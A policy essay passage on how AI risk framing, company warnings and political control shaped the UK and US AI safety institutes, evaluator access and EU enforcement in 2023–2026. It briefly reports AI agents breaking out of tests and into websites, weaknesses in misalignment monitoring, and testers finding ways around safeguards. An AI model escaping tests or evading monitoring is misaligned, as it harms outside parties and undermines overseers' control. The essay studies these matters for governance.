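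Headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

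One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance, and after they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose slightly, which could easily have been chance. The second result is a reason not to rule out distraction, but the third makes a large effect unlikely.

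The experiments measured how people felt just after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Unlike survey participants, officials must also divide limited time and money among risks. Suppose a legislative committee can hold ten hearings on AI in a year. A briefing on engineered viruses might leave its members more worried about viruses and no less worried about biased hiring software. If they then give six of the ten hearings to viruses, hiring software will still get less time than it would have had. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically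 occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones.

The findings also suggest that the British government was not simply following public opinion when it devoted its 2023 summit to misuse and loss of control, since most people seem to worry more about immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that messages about extinction had not mobilised the public for long, while concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. The summit's agenda more likely came from scientists, advisers, donors and executives than from voters.

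### The warnings of September 2026

In July 2026, before their chief executives went public, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help "buy time" to deal with emerging risks. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares it with three other open letters, including one that 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts, mainly from poorer countries, signed in October. Both groups of signatories blamed competition for the speed of development and wanted independent oversight. But the October letter emphasised human rights and existing inequalities, and few people signed more than one of the four letters.

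In September Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and called for a pause in AI development. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then said that the most advanced American models were dangerous, and that governments should regulate them and have them independently tested before release. OpenAI's Sam Altman attended a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), asked what the companies had to gain, and pointed to the coming midterm elections and their hopes of raising money on the stock market. A company about to sell shares has reason to look careful, but it also takes a risk by telling investors that its main product might endanger humanity.

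Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the focus on existential risk put Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position. She thought it drew attention away from existing risks, and noted that armed forces were already using AI systems to kill people. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

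These answers show that both companies had done more than talk, but they don't address Shoker's complaint about which risks the companies discussed. That complaint was harder to apply in 2026 than in 2023, because an AI agent that breaks out of a test and into someone's website harms the website's owner now and is also a small example of the loss of control that people had predicted. Military use fits Shoker's argument better, because neither company's warnings that month focused on it.

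Trump rejected the warnings. On 14 September he wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said he was a sufficient guardrail himself (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also asked why the heads of AI companies would want regulation (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026). Stigler's followers would ask the same question to examine the rules, not to dismiss the risk as Trump did.

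The accord of 29 September drew on the warnings but contained no regulation. The Associated Press wrote in *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (KQED, 2026) that by October the United States was further from governing AI than a few years earlier.

In September 2026, two of the leading developers failed to persuade President Trump that the risk was real, even though they agreed with each other, had direct access to him and could point to recent incidents. This suggests that company framing is less powerful than some critics think. The companies' earlier success with the argument about a race against China is weaker evidence of their power than it seemed, because Trump had believed in that race before they wrote to him. In September he used the same argument against them, calling the talk of danger a hoax designed to help China.

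## Who sets the safety institutes' agendas

Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute in November 2023. Neither country gave its institute a legal right to examine a model, so both institutes depend on developers' consent. Companies therefore have some control over what the institutes can study, even when their policy teams ask for nothing. Governments control the institutes' funding, choose their directors and can stop them publishing.

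Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### How an institute gets to test a model

Testing an unreleased model usually takes five steps, and the developer can limit the work at each of them.

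| Step | What normally happens | How the developer can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The company and the institute sign a memorandum or research agreement | Decline, or sign one with no dates or penalties |
| Access | The company supplies the model, ideally before release | Supply it late, or only with its safeguards on |
| Choice of tests | The institute decides what to look for | Withhold tools or technical details that some tests need |
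| Findings | The institute tells the company privately what it found | Fix only some faults, or release the model anyway |
| Publication | The institute, the company or both publish a summary | Cite commercial secrecy, or leave the results out of its own report |

The type of access affects what the tests can measure. A finished product may refuse to answer a question about nerve agents, so a tester with access only to that product can measure how well it refuses but not how much information it could provide without safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says OpenAI and Anthropic provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

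A company's release schedule can limit what a safety institute studies, even when no one refuses a request. In November 2026 CAISSI asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). A good uplift study needs volunteers, some of whom work without the model. Suppose an uplift study in biology takes six weeks and a company hands over its model two weeks before launch. The institute will probably run automated hacking tests instead, and officials will learn more about cyberattacks than about biology.

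Models with public weights are an exception, because an institute can download them and test them without asking anyone.

### Promised access in Britain

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share. At the Bletchley summit that November, Sunak said that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release.

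In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute on how long tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to a summary in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. These were fair questions, since the companies had launches to schedule. But no policy prevented a company from releasing a model that the institute thought dangerous, so the companies had little to fear from the results.

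Two months later *Politico* reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without first allowing time for British testing, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Meta's Nick Clegg told *Politico* that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

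*Politico* may have missed some tests, since the companies and the institute would both keep quiet about testing a secret model. UK AISI wrote that spring that it had tested a frontier model before its release and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. The dispute was hard to settle because no published text specified which models the companies had to share, or when. A company could therefore delay access without clearly breaking its promise.

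Access had improved by November 2024, when officials said the institute had tested 16 models in a year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). They said companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading". That is plausible, because developers get expert testing at public expense. But an institute that attracts models this way has to remain useful to the companies that supply them. The officials hoped that promised legislation would make it easier to work with more companies, but the government has since delayed its AI bill.

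### A new name and new partners

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed the institute and announced an agreement with Anthropic. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the new name as a change of focus, according to UKTN's *UK government strikes deal with Anthropic to bring AI to public services* (2025). The government said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The memorandum with Anthropic was mainly about using its Claude assistant to improve access to public services, according to ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*.

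No published evidence shows that any company asked for the word "safety" to be dropped, though the timing looks like a favour to one. A simpler explanation is that Britain wanted good relations with the new US administration, after Vice President Vance had dismissed talk of AI safety in Paris three days earlier. Anthropic is an unlikely source of pressure for the change because Amodei had just complained that the Paris summit took the dangers too lightly.

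Later agreements also combined safety research with business. Computer Weekly's *UK government signs partnership with OpenAI* describes a deal that covered security research, AI in public services and possible investment in data centres. A December 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind promised the institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models (DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*). Google DeepMind (2025) said this broadened the partnership from testing to research, and promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas. Their joint research includes checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

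DSIT, the technology department that signed these memoranda, also runs the institute. The same ministers therefore want developers to invest in Britain, sell to its public services and submit to its testers. An official who expected a critical report to upset an investment deal would have a reason to soften the report. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but because the institute is part of the department, it has little formal protection from such pressure.

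The institute's published priorities have changed less than its name.

| Date | Published priorities or topics |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Abilities that criminals or enemies could misuse; harm to society; security of AI systems; loss of control |
| April 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemistry and biology; safeguards; systems that act by themselves |
| February 2025 | National security and crime, with bias and freedom of speech excluded |
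| May and June 2026 | Cyberattacks; how hard AI is to oversee; AI's influence on people |

Weapons, hacking and loss of human control stayed on UK AISI's agenda throughout the period. Bias, which officials had counted among the harms to society in 2023, was the topic most clearly dropped. Some work on society continued, including a test published in June 2026 that was based on how people ask whether they are talking to an AI. Weapons, hacking and autonomy are also the main subjects of the leading developers' own safety frameworks. This overlap doesn't show who led, because the institute and the companies may have influenced each other, or both may have listened to the same researchers.

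Companies are more directly involved in research funding. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft joined the institute's Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as intended. The project's seven advisers include a Google DeepMind scientist, Sydney Levine (DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026)). Another adviser, Zico Kolter, is listed as a Carnegie Mellon professor but has also chaired OpenAI's safety committee. The group also includes independent academics such as Yoshua Bengio, and seven advisers can hardly dictate an institute's programme. Still, the list would be more useful if it gave Kolter's OpenAI role.

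### The American institute under two presidents

The US institute began with wide support from industry. In February 2024 its parent agency, NIST, announced a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups to help develop guidance. That April the US and UK institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access and staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute in August.

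In October more than 60 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to make the institute permanent by law. The companies may have wanted a stable group of experts to deal with, or hoped that a federal testing body would weaken the case for state laws. Congress did not act before the change of president, and Trump's officials were free to reshape the institute.

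In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent consortium members new instructions that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and added the aim of reducing "ideological bias". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had long complained about "woke" AI and was then advising Trump, so his views may have reached NIST without going through a company policy team. But Trump and many other Republicans held the same views.

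In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replaced the institute with CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still sets out CAISI's mandate, which limits its national security tests to "demonstrable risks", such as those from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. CAISI must also assess foreign AI and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. This last duty gives it a reason to avoid findings that foreign regulators could use, and American developers benefit from the duty whether or not they asked for it.

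The mandate's examples do not include loss of control. By October 2026, models had broken out of several companies' tests, and the institute joined two security agencies in publishing ten voluntary practices for such cases (NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026)). They include telling the government and sharing information with the public. The institute took up the subject because of real incidents, without a change in its mandate.

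On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Officials had also renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. That month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements and did not explain why. Outsiders therefore can't compare the terms the companies accepted from the two administrations.

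CAISI has remained short of money. It had about $15 million in 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and that Representative Jay Obernolte thought it needed close to $100 million a year.

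The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) included a separate section on CAISI. It would have authorised $100 million, moved the institute out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. A narrower bill would have written the institute's existing work into law, but a House budget rule capped the money at $20 million. The largest developers had been asking for a permanent institute since 2024, and this is one of their clearest public requests. Despite two years of support from companies and both parties, they still did not have one by mid-2026.

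### The White House takes control

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A department official said Fall had always been an interim choice (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). But in a letter to Lutnick, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had forced out both men. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, and in November the institute still had no permanent leader.

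Officials also ordered CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's June executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The executive order told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted in a letter that it also let the head of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd supported the security work but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible.

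Institutes have a decent reason for some secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can attack could help an attacker. That doesn't justify withholding every result. UK AISI kept publishing, and an institute can say whether a model passed or failed without explaining how to misuse it.

The pause was also narrower than some accounts imply. NIST released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and its list of publications includes a test of another model conducted jointly with Britain, work on GLM-5.3 and the October guidance. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, nevertheless describes the institute as having "stopped publishing its research". The testing that was no longer public was mainly of American models. Khanna complained that even the institute's reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda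 and censorship, which it was supposed to study under the AI Action Plan.

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute. Also in October, Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

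Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the institute prominence and money. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders could hardly detect such a change while the institute publishes nothing about American models.

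Political control explains these events better than company influence does. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI days before the *Journal* reported the pause. Burns lost the job because of his background at a leading developer. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the administration forced them off the market in June, but its results had little effect on that decision, according to Transformer. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders shaped the decision instead.

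Executives who can phone the president have less need to influence a small testing office, and their access becomes more valuable when decisions move to the White House. Developers whose models did badly in tests also benefit when the results aren't published. Companies may have gained from the change without causing it. Throughout, they could grant or refuse access to their models, while politicians decided who ran the institute and what it could say.

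### What joint testing found

The best argument for cooperation is that government testers have found faults the companies had missed. The two institutes published joint tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model the next month. In September 2025, according to CyberScoop, both companies described about a year of further work in which government researchers found a range of previously unknown weaknesses.

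OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites for a customer. Combined with a known weakness, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a customer's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways around its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI made changes in response to some of them. Anthropic said one finding from the British and American institutes had led it to restructure part of its safeguards.

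Finding these flaws required both inside information and outside testers. But the companies chose which examples to publish, and a company is more likely to describe a fault it fixed in a day than one it chose not to fix. The published examples show that joint testing can work, but not how often developers ignore the findings.

UK AISI's testing of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 served the public more directly. Anthropic's announcement of the model's hacking skills could have been a warning or an advertisement. The institute confirmed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that other countries then asked to learn from the institute. Governments without their own institute got a second opinion on a claim that previously only the developer could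 have checked.

Transformer found that the companies' published accounts of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. UK AISI's larger staff may explain the difference, but CAISI's findings may also have been classified, or the companies may have left them out. The difference is therefore weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's testers.

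In July, the two institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, and reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Because the weights were public, the institutes did not need the developer, Moonshot, to give them access, and they had little reason to soften their findings. But they also had no agreed way to get the fault fixed.

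### Moving between companies and institutes

The institutes hire from the companies they test. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister, previously worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who led research on aligning models at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute.

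People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October.

Someone who has trained a large model knows where its weaknesses are likely to be, and few people outside the companies have that experience. A former employee may also share old colleagues' assumptions about which risks matter, or hope to work with them again. Kwak described this sort of cultural capture, and it is just as hard to demonstrate here. It would help to compare tests designed by former company staff with tests designed by other people, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

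American conflict-of-interest law deals mainly with money and specific cases. Federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a decision that affects their own finances, including any shares they hold in a former employer. Ethics rules also normally bar them for a year from working on cases in which that employer is a party. After they leave government, they may never lobby it about a specific case they worked on, but they may take a job with the company involved.

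These rules have a gap that matters for agendas, because guidance for the whole industry usually doesn't count as a specific case, as a test of one company's model does. A scientist who had just left a developer, and owned no shares in it, might have to stay out of tests of its models but could still help write the guidance on testing every developer's models.

For up to two years after leaving government, British officials must normally seek approval for new jobs, and the government can attach conditions such as a ban on lobbying. Sunak accepted such a ban. The conditions carry no legal penalty, so compliance depends on people's concern for their reputations. Britain took a stricter approach in 2023, when it appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the institute's predecessor. Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built large AI models.

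### Private evaluators and the right to publish

In autumn 2026 two developers offered private evaluators terms that were in some ways better than those the US government's testers had. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

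| Tester | Who controls access | Who can hold back the findings |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | The developer | The administration |
| UK AISI | The developer | Unclear, because the detailed terms are not public |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

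METR soon used its freedom in a 20 October review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also reported seeing examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers would otherwise have missed this problem, though they couldn't inspect the examples themselves.

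The evaluators are less independent than bank examiners, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose them and can decline to renew the terms, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators also get less access and more limited rights to publish. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, as does an institute that depends on voluntary access.

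The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that developers no longer choose their own. Fees from companies that opted in would fund it. The proposal overstates the problem when it says safety claims rely "entirely" on tests by companies or by assessors they choose, since UK AISI is neither a company nor an assessor chosen by one. Neutral assignment would still remove a conflict of interest, including for the auditors that signatories of the September 2026 accord are to hire. The proposal's weakness is the opt-in fee, because the companies that most need an audit may not opt in.

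Outside evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

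The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, but said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI was right about these three people. A company has to protect some secrets, including details that would help thieves or hackers, and an employee can break confidentiality rules with good intentions. But even if OpenAI was right, staff will say less to evaluators if they believe a frank conversation could end their careers. OpenAI's agreement with METR, five weeks later, gave the evaluator formal access but could not by itself make employees candid.

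### The EU's power to demand a model

The European Union, by contrast, can compel developers of general-purpose models to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents and, if they don't settle whether a company is complying, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also investigate suspected systemic risks, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code.

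A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. British and American testers who find a serious fault can only recommend a fix.

Even with legal power, officials have to know what to ask for, and the developer still has the advantage of knowing which documents exist and which tests gave awkward results. The Commission could also hold back from using its powers for reasons that have little to do with safety, because it wants AI investment and has come under pressure from Washington over its rules.

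The first large test of the AI Act may come soon. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the hacking incidents during their tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the AI Office can demand access to a model once it is on sale, but American and British testers will still see unreleased models only when a developer invites them.
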